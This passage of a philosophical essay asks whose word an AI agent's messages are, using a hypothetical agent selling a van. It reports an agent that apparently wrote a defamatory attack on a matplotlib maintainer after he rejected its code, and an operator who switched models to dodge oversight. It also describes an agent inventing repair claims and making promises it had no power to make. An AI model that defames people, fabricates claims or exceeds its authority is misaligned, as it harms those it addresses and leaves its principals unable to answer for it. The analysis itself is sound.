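The dishonest person may also be someone who designed the system or paid for its design. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Nickel counts the directions as insincere because the system is meant to give the fastest route and its designers deliberately made it fail. Similarly, if a marketplace trained its agents to describe worn parts as new to sell more vans, the marketplace would be dishonest even though Ana was not.

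When the principal is a company, it is harder to say whose beliefs matter. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet in the library on Fridays if the location, time and facilities are all suitable. A third of the members think the location is unsuitable, another third object to the time, and the rest object to the facilities. Two thirds therefore vote yes on each condition, and the club announces that the library meets all its requirements, although no member believes this. Ludwig thinks the announcement is sincere as long as the members are jointly committed to acting on it. So a customer who asks a company's agent about refunds needs to know whether the company has committed itself to acting on the answer, even if no employee believes it, and an answer that the agent made up doesn't show that commitment.

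### Gist and detail

In February 2015 an interviewer asked Marie Harf, a US State Department spokeswoman, how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State. She replied, "I think there's a few stages here", and said the government was currently trying to take the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. Ludwig thinks a reporter could fairly write that the Obama administration claimed to have a plan in several stages, beginning with that effort. But it would be wrong to write that the administration claimed Harf thought there were a few stages. When a spokesperson chooses her own words, she commits her principal only to the gist that the principal meant her to convey.

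How much discretion a principal gives a spokesperson also determines what he may disavow. If he gave her a script, he may disavow whatever she adds to it. If he gave her discretion, he may disavow anything that clearly contradicts his instructions and any detail more specific than he meant to convey. In April 2017 Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, claimed that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons. Ludwig notes that nobody took the administration to be committed to that claim.

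Principals can exploit this freedom. When an interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, another Trump spokesperson, whether Trump disbelieved Obama's denial of having ordered surveillance, she replied that she herself did not find Obama credible, but declined to say what Trump believed. Ludwig thinks this invited viewers to take her opinion as the administration's, while leaving the administration free to deny it later.

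A principal may instead endorse what his spokesperson said, even if she went beyond her authority. He then stands behind it as if he had intended it all along. Ludwig suggests that silence often counts as endorsement if the principal clearly knows what she said and has had a chance to disavow it.

### What Ana can disavow

Harf's details filled out a plan the administration really had. Ana had told her agent nothing about the van's condition, so the claim about the belt had nothing to fill out, and by Ludwig's test she can disavow it. She could do so even if she had written "tell buyers it's in good shape", since the claim that the van got a new timing belt in March is much more specific than that.

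Ana would find it harder to disavow the promise. Ludwig mentions in a footnote that some proxies can make decisions for a principal as well as report his views. Someone with a general power of attorney can commit her principal to things he never thought of, because he meant her to have that power. Selling a van requires making arrangements with buyers, and it is ordinary to hold it for a few days for a serious one. If "sell the van" gave the agent the power to do this, the promise binds Ana although she never thought about Friday. Unlike Owens's bridegroom, who made his vows by accident, she deliberately put the agent in charge of the sale. But she could reply that she only wanted it to find interested buyers, and her five-word instruction doesn't show whether this is true.

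Different instructions would have led to different results.

| What Ana types | The statement about the belt | The promise to hold the van |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell the van, be helpful" | She can disavow it | Unclear, because she may or may not have given the agent this power |
| "Answer questions about repairs from my invoices, and hold it for up to a week if someone is serious" | Hers if an invoice supports it, but not if the agent made it up | Hers |
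| "Tell buyers the belt is new, and don't hold it for anyone" | Hers, and a lie if she knows that the belt is old | She can disavow it |

The vaguer the instruction, the more Ana can disavow. Her instruction doesn't include a price, so if the agent had offered the van for $4,000, she could have said she never intended that either. Almost the only message she couldn't disavow is that the van is for sale. This rewards careless sellers, because Ana can afterwards keep the messages that help her and disown the rest, while a seller who writes a page of instructions has to stand by whatever her agent says in line with them.

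Ludwig points out that vagueness is also useful to human principals because it lets them edit the record later. But if a president keeps disowning his press secretary, reporters will soon stop listening to her, and she can tell them what he told her to say. Ben, by contrast, is buying one van from a stranger and can't see what Ana typed to her agent. It seems unfair to let an intention that only Ana knows about determine what her agent's messages commit her to, when she could easily have made it clearer. The law of agency has its own ways of dealing with this problem.

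Ludwig's suggestion about silence helps Ben only if Ana reads the messages. If she sees the promise on Tuesday and says nothing, he can treat her as having endorsed it. If she never opens the conversation, she hasn't endorsed anything, so she may benefit from not looking. This problem rarely arises with a human spokesperson, because the principal hears about public statements through the news, but an AI agent may exchange hundreds of private messages that its principal never sees.

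Ben would also gain more from Ana endorsing the promise than from her endorsing the statement. If she writes to him that she will honour the hold, he has everything a promise from her would have given him. If she writes that she stands by the claim about the belt but doesn't check it, he gains someone who must answer for the claim but no better reason to think it true.

Ana would still have obligations even if she were right to disavow the statement. Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy who exceeds her authority becomes the author of what she did and must make up for the damage, though the principal may also be liable for not supervising her properly. An AI agent usually has nothing to pay with, so supervision matters more. Ana told almost nothing to a system that invents details, then left it to deal with buyers. Ben can complain about that even if he accepts that the statement was not hers,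 and he can reasonably ask for the $80 he spent on the train. Ana must also correct the statement as soon as she learns of it.

### Machines as proxies

Nickel was one of the first philosophers to treat machines as proxy speakers. In 2013 he wrote about systems such as Google's route directions, which could guide a driver from Amsterdam to Irkutsk in more than a hundred steps. Perhaps no one had ever considered those directions before, so it is odd to call an engineer their author. Nickel therefore divides authorship between the machine, which supplies the content, and a person or company, which gives the words their force as an assertion or a promise. He calls it "absurd" to hold the machine accountable.

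In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of wholewheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. She has to speak and adapt to what she finds in the shop, but she doesn't need all the abilities of an adult. If someone asks why she bought wholewheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer. Nickel adds that this holds as long as Lisa does her job adequately. Ana's agent hasn't, so the example can't settle her case.

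In another of his examples, which comes closer, an airline's system sells tickets at old prices because it hasn't been updated with a recent increase. The airline then claims that the sales aren't binding because they don't reflect its intentions. But it installed the system to agree prices with customers, so the comparison with a power of attorney, on which the sales stand, fits much better than Ludwig's rule about details, which would seem to support the airline because it never intended those prices. Nickel thinks that legal and institutional norms will partly determine who is responsible in such cases, and that without them nobody may be. If he is right, whose words these are depends partly on the norms people adopt.

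Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, set a stricter limit, on which a machine can perform speech acts for a principal when it acts within commitments the principal already has. Suppose a state taxes income at 6% and a woman earns $50,000. The state is committed to demanding $3,000 from her before anyone writes to her, and the official who sends the letter only puts that commitment into words. It is enough that he aims to inform her and has the authority to do so, without elaborate intentions about her recognising his intentions.

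Green and Michel think that a machine could have such an aim without being conscious, if it represented how things are and how they should be changed. They contrast two imaginary systems run by German authorities. One automatically sends a €50 fine to anyone its cameras catch speeding. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no such representations. The other is a fleet of roadside robots that question drivers and, depending on the answers, give a warning or a fine of up to €20. They argue that these robots really warn and assert on behalf of the police. If this argument works, it avoids Tiehen's objection that language models can't have intentions about other people's minds.

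Their limit suits a tax office better than a van sale, because Ana had no commitments about belts for the agent to put into words. If she had decided to sell to the first person who offered $6,000, the agent could have accepted Ben's offer for her. If she had committed to standing by whatever her invoices showed, it could have told him what they showed. Green and Michel give only sufficient conditions for a machine to speak for someone, so they don't rule out other ways. But where their conditions hold, the principal has little reason to disavow what the machine says, since it adds nothing to what she was already committed to.

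Chirag Arora has refined the proxy view so that it requires less of machines. Williams and Bayne report that this version counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions, and they think it therefore misses what is special about advanced chatbots. In a dilemma they take from Butlin and Viebahn, a proxy that only reads out a script conveys the principal's assertion, while one that interprets the principal's views makes its own assertions about what she believes. The second kind of proxy therefore needs the understanding and the stake in its own credibility that critics say machines lack.

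This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the proxy view to explain what chatbots are doing, but less so for Ben, who wants to know what Ana has to answer for. A shop's electronic label can commit the shop to a price, even if software changes the price every hour and the label doesn't understand money, because the shop put the label there for customers to rely on. Arora's undemanding version may be better on this question, because whether Ana is bound should not depend on how sophisticated her software is.

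Garcia-Godinez would resist this, because on his account only an agent that can act intentionally and accept the role can be a proxy. A dog can't, so if it bites a postman, its owner may have to pay, but nobody thinks that she bit him. If Ana's agent is more like a dog than a press officer, she may have to pay for the harm it does, but she has not told or promised Ben anything. She might then owe him his train fare, but not the extra $1,000 he would pay for a similar van elsewhere, because that claim depends on a promise.

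Ludwig's idea of a status function suggests a way round the problem. Only an agent can be a spokesperson, but a $20 bill has a status function without being an agent. People could accept an AI agent's messages as committing the person who set it to work, even if the agent itself fills no role. A dog's bite could not commit its owner in this way, because nobody treats bites as a way of making promises. Ludwig does not make this proposal himself, and it would work only if people adopted the practice. But if they did, Ana could be bound by her agent's messages even while questions about the agent's mind remained unsettled.

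### Ana, the marketplace or the developer?

Nickel assigns responsibility to the person or company that deploys a system. Green and Michel describe machines as proxies for their human creators, though their examples are of authorities that deploy them. Arora allows for both designers and deployers. These answers suit a tax office that runs its own software. A personal agent such as Ana's also has a user, so there may be three candidates for responsibility: the company that trained the model, the marketplace that may have built the agent from it, and Ana, who told the agent to sell her van.

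*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* calls a wider version of this difficulty the Moral Proxy Problem. It is often unclear whether an artificial agent acts as a proxy for its individual user or for those higher up, such as designers, distributors and regulators. The paper is about decisions that impose risks, but the same uncertainty affects speech. Each party can try to shift responsibility to another, Ana by saying that she never mentioned a belt and the companies by saying that they aren't selling a van.

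Ludwig's conditions help here because they focus on whom the agent was supposed to represent. Ben replied to Ana's advertisement, and only she could sell him the van or keep it for him. Neither company has taken a position on the van's timing belt. Ana is therefore the natural principal for statements about the van. If the agent adds that the marketplace refunds buyers within 30 days, that statement may be the marketplace's, provided the marketplace authorised the agent to explain its rules. An agent can have different principals for different sentences in the same message, much as Harf switched between giving her own opinion and describing her government's plan.

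One person can be to blame for a statement that counts as someone else's word. If the agent tends to invent repairs when a seller gives it no information, the developer may be more to blame than Ana for the false claim. Ben would then have a complaint about a badly made product, but the developer still isn't the person who told him about the belt and can't keep the van for him until Friday.

Some messages may have no natural principal. *The AI agent that bit back*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, discusses an AI agent that published a defamatory statement in what the article calls the Shambaugh case. It suggests that when no human has decided what an agent will say, it may be better to place accountability at the level of system design. This is reasonable for defamation, where the victim mainly cares about the harm to his reputation and need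 not be the person addressed. It would suit Ben less well, because he wants a particular seller to keep a particular promise.

This question is harder to answer when agents pass work on to other agents. Ana's agent might ask a second agent to negotiate the price. According to Garcia-Godinez, a proxy may authorise further proxies for the same principal unless the principal has limited its power to do so. Ana set no such limit, so a second agent she has never heard of might also commit her.

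### Duties to a particular listener

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that the proxy view fails for advanced chatbots, whichever person or company the chatbot is said to speak for. He begins with an example from Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap. A lift that learns from its passengers' movements leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so it is hard to find anyone to blame. Critics reply that this is an accident and that nobody has to answer for it.

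Löhr thinks this reply does not work for speech. If a user receives a promise, someone owes that user something, and calling what happened an unlucky accident denies that it was a promise. Such duties are also owed to a particular person, as Ana's would be owed to Ben and not to his sister. A company may be responsible to the public for its products without owing a particular user a duty to make a particular sentence true. Löhr calls the situation where nobody has that duty a speech act responsibility gap.

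He illustrates this with an imaginary home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. The manual warns her to expect mistakes at first. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible for some of what the assistant says. Amazon should apologise if the assistant makes racist remarks, and if she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But suppose the assistant tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or promises to buy a new product on the day it comes out and fails to do so. Amazon's technicians find no defect. The assistant is still learning, and they can't see why it made the mistake or teach it for her. Löhr concludes that it would be inappropriate for her to resent Amazon for what the assistant said, although she would be entitled to complain of a defective product if such mistakes went on for too long.

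So either the assistant doesn't really speak, in which case Löhr thinks we have no language for what it does, or we have to widen our idea of responsibility so that it can apply to the assistant itself. Löhr prefers the second option.

The drawbacks of the first option are smaller than he suggests. When a machine produces sentences that its makers designed to convey information, Green and Michel call this verbal signalling, and it doesn't require the machine to assert anything. The owner can still call the signal about the weather false and trust the next one less. A promise is harder to redescribe this way. If the assistant only signals that it will buy the product, she has only a forecast, which is a real loss if she thought she had a promise. But this is more a reason for designers to avoid the language of promising than a reason to think that the machine owes her something.

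Extending responsibility to the assistant would not give her much more. The assistant can already explain and correct itself, and calling it responsible would not give it money to compensate her or make its apologies sincere. The change might even help Amazon, which could refer her complaints to its own product.

Löhr also infers too quickly that Amazon owes the owner nothing for a mistake because it is not to blame for it. Even a blameless speaker has to correct a false statement, as Ana would if a garage had deceived her. A company can also take responsibility in advance for mistakes it can't foresee, as an insurer does. Amazon in effect does the opposite when it warns the owner in its manual not to rely on what she hears. So Amazon never gave her its word about the weather, which may explain why she can't complain to it, without any appeal to machine learning.

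The argument may work in the home, but it depends heavily on the assistant learning from the person it talks to. There, the owner who chose and trains the assistant is also the person it misleads. Ben neither chose nor trained the agent he is dealing with. Ana chose it, decided how much to tell it and will keep the money from the sale. If it has learned from months of her messages, Ben has more reason to hold her to what it says, because she has shaped how it speaks. Löhr accepts that the proxy view works for buying things through Alexa, where the assistant stands between customer and company much as a lawyer would. Selling Ben a van is the same sort of transaction, and the promise to hold it for him is part of the sale.

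The objection still has some force against Ana. She could not have predicted the sentence about the belt, and if Ben asks how she knows, she has no grounds of her own to give. She can fairly be blamed for being careless with the agent, but that fault doesn't quite match what Ben is owed as the person addressed, a true statement with good grounds behind it. If she disavows the statement and he can't hold the agent to it either, he has no one to hold to it, which is the kind of gap Löhr describes. Whether this happens depends on when principals may disavow what their agents say. A rule that made Ana answer for everything her agent told buyers would close the gap, but only by holding her to claims she never made, the danger Sparrow and Flenady warn of.

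Ana could have prevented the trouble more easily than Ben, by telling the agent about the van or by reading its messages. That supports a rule that she must honour ordinary arrangements such as the hold, correct the agent's false statements and pay for the losses they cause, even if she never intended any of them. The case for this rule is weaker when the listener has shaped what the agent says. Suppose Ben had falsely told the agent that Ana had already agreed to keep the van for him, and the agent had replied that it would hold the van until Friday. Ben would then be much more like the owner of Löhr's assistant, and Ana could fairly refuse to be bound.

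## Which obligations and remedies disappear?

Ana sold the van by letting an AI agent answer Ben on its own. She could instead have answered him herself, had the agent draft replies and read each one before sending it, or paid Rosa, a broker who sells second-hand vans for a commission, to answer him.

The table shows what happens to each of the obligations and remedies that come with Ana's own word in the four arrangements. It assumes that Rosa says only what Ana has empowered her to say, and that no rule yet makes sellers responsible for everything their agents tell buyers.

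| | Ana speaks | Rosa speaks for her | The agent drafts, Ana approves | The agent speaks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: grounds | Survives | Survives, and Rosa needs grounds too | Survives | Weakens |
| Statement: sincerity | Survives | Survives for both | Survives | Vanishes if the agent made the claim up |
| Statement: reasons | Survives | Survives, and Ben can ask either | Weakens | Weakens |
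| Statement: correction | Survives | Survives for both | Survives | Weakens |
| Statement: blame | Survives | Survives for both | Survives | Weakens |
| Promise: performance | Survives | Survives | Survives | Vanishes if the agent had no power to promise |
| Promise: warning | Survives | Survives for both | Survives | Weakens |
| Promise: release | Survives | Survives | Survives | Vanishes if the agent had no power to promise |
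| Promise: repair | Survives | Survives, and Rosa may owe something too | Survives | Weakens |

Approving a draft changes little, because Ana adopts its claims as her own when she sends it. If the draft mentions a new belt that she doesn't remember buying, she has to check the claim or cut it. Giving reasons is harder, because when Ben asks how she knows, she may only be able to say that the software suggested it. That is a poor answer, but it comes from the person who owes him one, and he can blame her for sending a claim she hadn't checked, even if she never read the draft.

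When the agent speaks alone, Ana still owes it to Ben to set it up with some care and to correct its mistakes once she learns of them, but she may never learn of them. The promise goes wrong for a similar reason. On Thursday the agent has a record of the promise but may have no record of the sale, while Ana knows about the sale but not about the promise. If she had made the promise herself, she would have known both facts and could have warned Ben.

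The clearest loss is the obligation to be sincere. If Ana herself had made up the claim about the new belt, Ben could have accused her of lying, which people treat much more seriously than carelessness. Because her agent made it up, he can complain only that she was careless with her software. If she never gave the agent the power to make promises, he also loses his claim to the van.

### The broker's own reputation

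If Ana uses the AI agent instead of Rosa, Ben loses a second person who would have answered to him. Ana is responsible for the sale either way, but Rosa, like Garcia-Godinez's estate agent, would share the blame for a defect she knew about. Ben could also seek a remedy from her if Ana had moved abroad or spent the money.

Rosa's reputation may protect him better than Ana's does. Ana sells a van perhaps once in ten years and has little reason to care what van buyers think of her. Rosa hopes to sell forty this year, to people who talk to one another and use the same few mechanics. If fear of complaints makes speakers careful, as Nickel thinks, it should affect Rosa much more than Ana.

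Rosa also has her own opinion of the van, because she has looked at the engine and read the service book. If Ana tells her the belt is new but it looks cracked, Rosa will doubt it, and she can explain to Ben how she knows what she tells him. Ana's agent has only the information in its files. How much this matters depends on the job. A press officer needn't believe everything she says for a president, but people expect a broker to have looked at what she is selling.

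Finally, Rosa can refuse to pass on a lie. If Ana asks her to describe an old belt as new, Rosa has a reason to refuse because she risks sharing the blame, and she may warn Ben. Developers can train AI agents to refuse too, but Ana can then give the job to a different model, and the one that refused is unlikely to tell anybody. This probably matters most in large organisations. A company that wanted to mislead ten thousand customers by telephone would need many employees to cooperate, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. With AI agents, it might need only a few people to write the instructions.

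Human brokers don't always help buyers in these ways. Rosa earns nothing unless the van sells, which gives her a reason to keep quiet about the belt. A call-centre worker who reads from a script under a false first name has little reputation to lose and little freedom to depart from it, so the customer would lose much less if an AI agent replaced him.

### Who answered for the attack on Scott Shambaugh?

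In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the account seemed to belong to an AI agent, and Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

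The post was about 1,100 words long, and it persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun, and at first nobody admitted to running it. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously after about six days. In statements that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI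 agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Shambaugh thinks it is 75% likely that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account has since become inactive.

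Someone did answer for the attack, but only in part. Shambaugh received an explanation he couldn't check and a conditional apology from the agent's operator. Because nobody knows who the operator is, nobody can trust them less in future. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, which left no single developer to ask.

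The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, the reporter, Benj Edwards, had a fever. He pasted Shambaugh's blog post into ChatGPT, ended up with paraphrases, and didn't check them against the original. The site took the article down after two days, and its editor-in-chief apologised. Edwards publicly accepted the blame and said his co-author had played no part in the error. The site later fired him.

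Shambaugh sees this as accountability working. Readers knew whom to be unhappy with, and both the reporter and the publication had a reputation to win back. Software produced false words in both cases, but here Edwards and Ars Technica had put their names to them.

Before AI agents, victims of vicious anonymous posts didn't know who had written them either, but a person had meant each post. If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, nobody decided to attack him, and even if he learned the operator's full name, he could blame that person only for carelessness.

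### When a more accurate agent costs Ben more

Someone might accept all this and still prefer to deal with agents, because they make fewer mistakes. Invented numbers help to show what is at stake. Suppose that a false claim about the van costs Ben $800. Ana's own claims are false 5% of the time, and in half of those cases she pays him back in full. His expected loss, which is what he would lose on average over many such purchases, is the chance of a false claim, times its cost, times the share of cases in which he recovers nothing:

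0.05 × $800 × 0.5 = $20

The agent's claims are false only 3% of the time, but Ben never recovers anything, so his expected loss is 0.03 × $800 = $24. If he could recover his money as often as he does from Ana, his expected loss would fall to $12.

| | False claims | Cases in which Ana pays | Ben's expected loss | Ana's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana speaks | 5% | Half | $20 | $20 | $40 |
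| The agent speaks, without recovery | 3% | None | $24 | $0 | $24 |
| The agent speaks, with recovery | 3% | Half | $12 | $12 | $24 |

Without recovery, Ben does worse with the more accurate source. He would do as well as he does with Ana if its error rate fell to 2.5%, or if it stayed at 3% and he got his money back for one in six errors.

Someone who thinks that only evidence matters would reply that Ben's belief is better supported when it comes from the agent, because 97% of the agent's claims are true, compared with 95% of Ana's. On this view, a refund would affect Ben's bank balance but not what he knows. The same person could add that a refund only moves a loss from Ben to Ana. Together, Ben and Ana lose an average of $40 per sale when Ana speaks and $24 when the agent does. If Ben's share seems unfair, he could buy insurance, or Ana could take $4 off the price.

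Most of this reply is right. The example is about standing and doesn't imply that Ben knows less. But the reply treats the 3% error rate as fixed, when it may depend on who pays for the mistakes. If Ana bears half of the losses, the agent's mistakes cost her $12 on an average sale, so she has a reason to spend a few minutes giving it her invoices. If she bears none, she has no financial reason to do so, and the error rate may rise. Insurance would also leave Ben without an explanation.

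### Which model is speaking?

Ben can use the 3% as evidence only if he knows about it. Finding it out is harder than it sounds because error rates differ widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Max" means the firm ran the model at its maximum effort setting.

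| Model | How often it guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

Ana's agent faced this kind of question when Ben asked about the belt, because she had told it nothing. The rates may not carry over from general knowledge to one seller's van, but suppose they do. In 100 of 200 conversations like Ben's, the agent has the right invoice and reports it correctly. In the other 100, it has nothing to go on. An agent built on Gemini 4 Argon would invent an answer in 4 of those, so about 4% of its answers overall would be inventions. One built on GPT-6.2 Astra would invent an answer in 59, so the share would be 37%. If all the inventions were false and Ben recovered nothing, relying on an answer would cost him about $31 on average with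 the first agent and $297 with the second.

Ben would read the same confident sentence from either. Like the driver who heard Rebecca's and Umar's traffic reports, he would have no reason to prefer one to the other, so neither would help him decide whether to buy the van.

A model's general reputation could also mislead him. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than any other model in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. Knowing which company made the model isn't enough either. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 48%, but Carbon also guesses more, giving about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with Argon's 2. If a marketplace replaced Argon with Carbon, buyers would get more correct answers and more false ones, and might not notice any change.

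Ben may not know how reliable Ana is either, but he knows roughly how owners learn about their vans, and he can ask how long she has had this one. To judge the agent the same way, he would need to know which model it uses and whether it has seen an invoice.

### Words that a person adopts

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people should not share text from a large language model as if someone had written it. Readers want to know what the writer thinks, to ask follow-up questions, and to have the writer stake some reputation on being right. According to the essay, generated text offers none of this, and would not be the sender's own testimony even if language models turned out to have minds.

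The essay also gives a good reason to trace claims to their source. In its example, David thinks that his community should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob were each relying on Eve, so David has only one witness. Agents make it easy to count one source as several. If three sellers' agents all tell Ben that this type of belt lasts ten years, he may think that three sources agree, when all three agents could be running on the same model and repeating the same guess.

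TsviBT advises anyone thinking of sharing generated text to share the prompt instead. This is the right advice for the original sale, because Ben would have learned from "Sell the van, be helpful" that Ana had said nothing about a belt, which was more useful to him than the fluent reply he got. The advice works less well when Ana has given the agent thirty invoices and corrected several drafts, since Ben would have to read them all. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that a long exchange with a model can't always be recovered from a prompt.

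If Ana reads "new timing belt in March" in a draft, finds the invoice and presses send, she believes the claim and has grounds for it, and Ben can ask her about it. She couldn't have improved the wording in any way that matters to him. The essay argues that someone who hasn't investigated a surprising claim shouldn't share it, and that someone who has could write something better than the model did. That may be true of an essay, where readers want to see the author's thinking, but it isn't true of Ana's sentence about the timing belt.

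TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the sender changes the text, but says that thinking about a text without changing it can't make it truer. That is correct, but checking the text gives Ana grounds for it that she didn't have before, even if she changes nothing. Whether she could defend the words is therefore a better guide to whether they are hers than how much she edited.

Another commenter's test helps explain why the argument is persuasive about some texts and not others. It compares two hypothetical posts, one containing a very long number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, as any reader can easily check, and the other containing Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The first would be just as valuable if a language model had generated it, but the second would be worthless. Ana's claim about the belt falls between these two cases. An invoice can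 support it without her, but until Ben sees one, he is relying on her having been there.

First-person claims can still be honest when a machine helped write the text. The same commenter had doubts about a LessWrong post that its author had finished with the model Claude Opus 4.1, because it included remarks about the author's teenage years. The author then published his original draft, which contained those remarks word for word. They were honest because he had written them before he used the model. A third commenter compares generated text to the work of ghostwriters, who have always raised the same problem but cost too much for most people. The essay's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that speaks alone and for text the sender hasn't checked, but not for words that someone has properly made their own.

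### Speech that a person has to do herself

Some speech loses part of its value when AI writes it, even if a person adopts the words, because it matters that this particular person composed them. Apologies are the most familiar example. In February 2026, a woman in Christchurch, New Zealand, who was awaiting sentence for arson and other offences, sent letters of apology to the judge and the victims. The judge, Tom Gilbert, suspected that she had used AI. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that he asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending", and concluded from the results that AI had generated her letters too. TheLawyerMag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology* reports that she confirmed it.

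Her lawyer had asked for a 10% reduction in the sentence. Briefly's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* reports that Gilbert allowed 5% and thought even that might be "reasonably generous". The letters may not explain the whole difference, since she had also taunted a police officer after biting him. She may have been sorry but bad at writing letters. But a letter that anyone can produce in a few seconds is weak evidence of remorse. By signing the letters, she still accepted responsibility for what she had done, and the victims could hold her to that.

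Thanks work in a similar way, and they can give offence when an agent sends them on its own. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an email of "deep gratitude" from an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) describes his furious reaction. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar message and complained in *Thanks AI!* that it expressed "an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever".

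Hickey's complaint applies to the email Pike received. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind* reports that the email came from AI Village, a public experiment whose organisers had given a group of agents the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". No person had felt grateful to Pike and asked an agent to tell him. Unlike Shambaugh, Pike could at least find out who to complain to. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded under his own name, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience", and defended the experiment.

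If Ana had been grateful to Pike and had used AI to find the words, he would have been right to conclude that a stranger valued his work enough to write. Similarly, suppose that Ben's father dies and a friend who can't think what to say sends Ben a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote. Ben may be a little disappointed if he finds out, but his friend did think of him and wanted to comfort him. If the friend has instead told an agent to watch for deaths among his contacts and send suitable messages, he may not even know that Ben's father has died, and even a good letter lacks the personal thought that Ben would have valued.

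Sworn evidence is stricter, because the person has to have been there. The LessWrong essay mentions that people accused of something want to face their accuser, to have her testify under penalty of perjury, and not to be condemned on hearsay, meaning second-hand reports. If Ana swears that she watched a mechanic fit the belt, the other side can question her about where she was standing and what he used. A lawyer or an AI agent may help her draft a statement, but neither can remember the repair for her. Rosa couldn't swear to Ana's memories either, but she could testify to what she saw when she opened the bonnet. A seller who replaces Rosa with an agent therefore also removes a possible witness.

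Political voice is harder to classify, because democracies already delegate most of it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book on AI and democracy, imagines software that learns a citizen's views and helps her vote on hundreds of ballot questions. When her past behaviour makes her position clear, the proxy wouldn't need to consult her. Eventually, millions of such proxies might debate and vote on laws in a single legislature. The extract argues that this would be less strange than it sounds, because people already leave most political decisions to institutions they barely see.

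But an elected representative resembles Rosa. She has her own reputation and duties, can refuse to support a measure she thinks dishonest, and must explain herself to voters, who can remove her. If each citizen's software voted directly, nobody would have that role. The extract raises a different worry, which it traces to Aristotle. People form their political preferences by learning, talking and arguing, rather than starting with a complete set that a machine could read. Citizens who leave the arguing to their proxies may therefore have fewer convictions to represent. This gives them a reason to do some of it themselves, even if the proxy predicts their votes perfectly.

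### Records, patience and access

An agent also gives Ben a record of everything it tells him, which Ana and Rosa might not. If Rosa tells him over the telephone that the belt is new, he may later have only his memory against hers. Shambaugh used the public log of MJ Rathbun's activity to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published its attack eight hours in. This is part of his case that it acted alone. Few human employees leave such a detailed trail. But he couldn't tell from the log who was running the agent, so a good record of what an agent said doesn't replace knowing who is responsible for it.

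Ben may also find an agent easier to question. He can ask it about the belt ten times at two in the morning without annoying anyone. He can ask to see the invoice without seeming to accuse anyone of lying, whereas Ana might take the request as a refusal to trust her, as we would expect from Hinchman's account of telling. If he asks more questions, he may get better evidence than he would have got from Ana while trying to be polite.

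People who struggle to speak for themselves may gain the most. Without an agent, a seller with a severe stammer or little English may have to depend on a relative or not sell at all. If she tells the agent what to say and it says it, she can make statements and promises that buyers can hold her to, and she and other people then have more commitments to each other than before. In politics, AI Frontiers suggests that proxies could help citizens who don't have time to read several dense pages about each ballot question, and could raise participation among poorer groups, provided everyone has equal access to them.

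The extract also suggests proxies for children, animals and future generations. None of them could appoint a proxy or disavow what it said, so someone else would have to do both. The seller with little English has a milder form of this problem. She relies on the agent because she can't easily write to Ben, and her limited English also makes it hard to check what the agent has told him.

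## How do people behave when AI speaks for them or to them?

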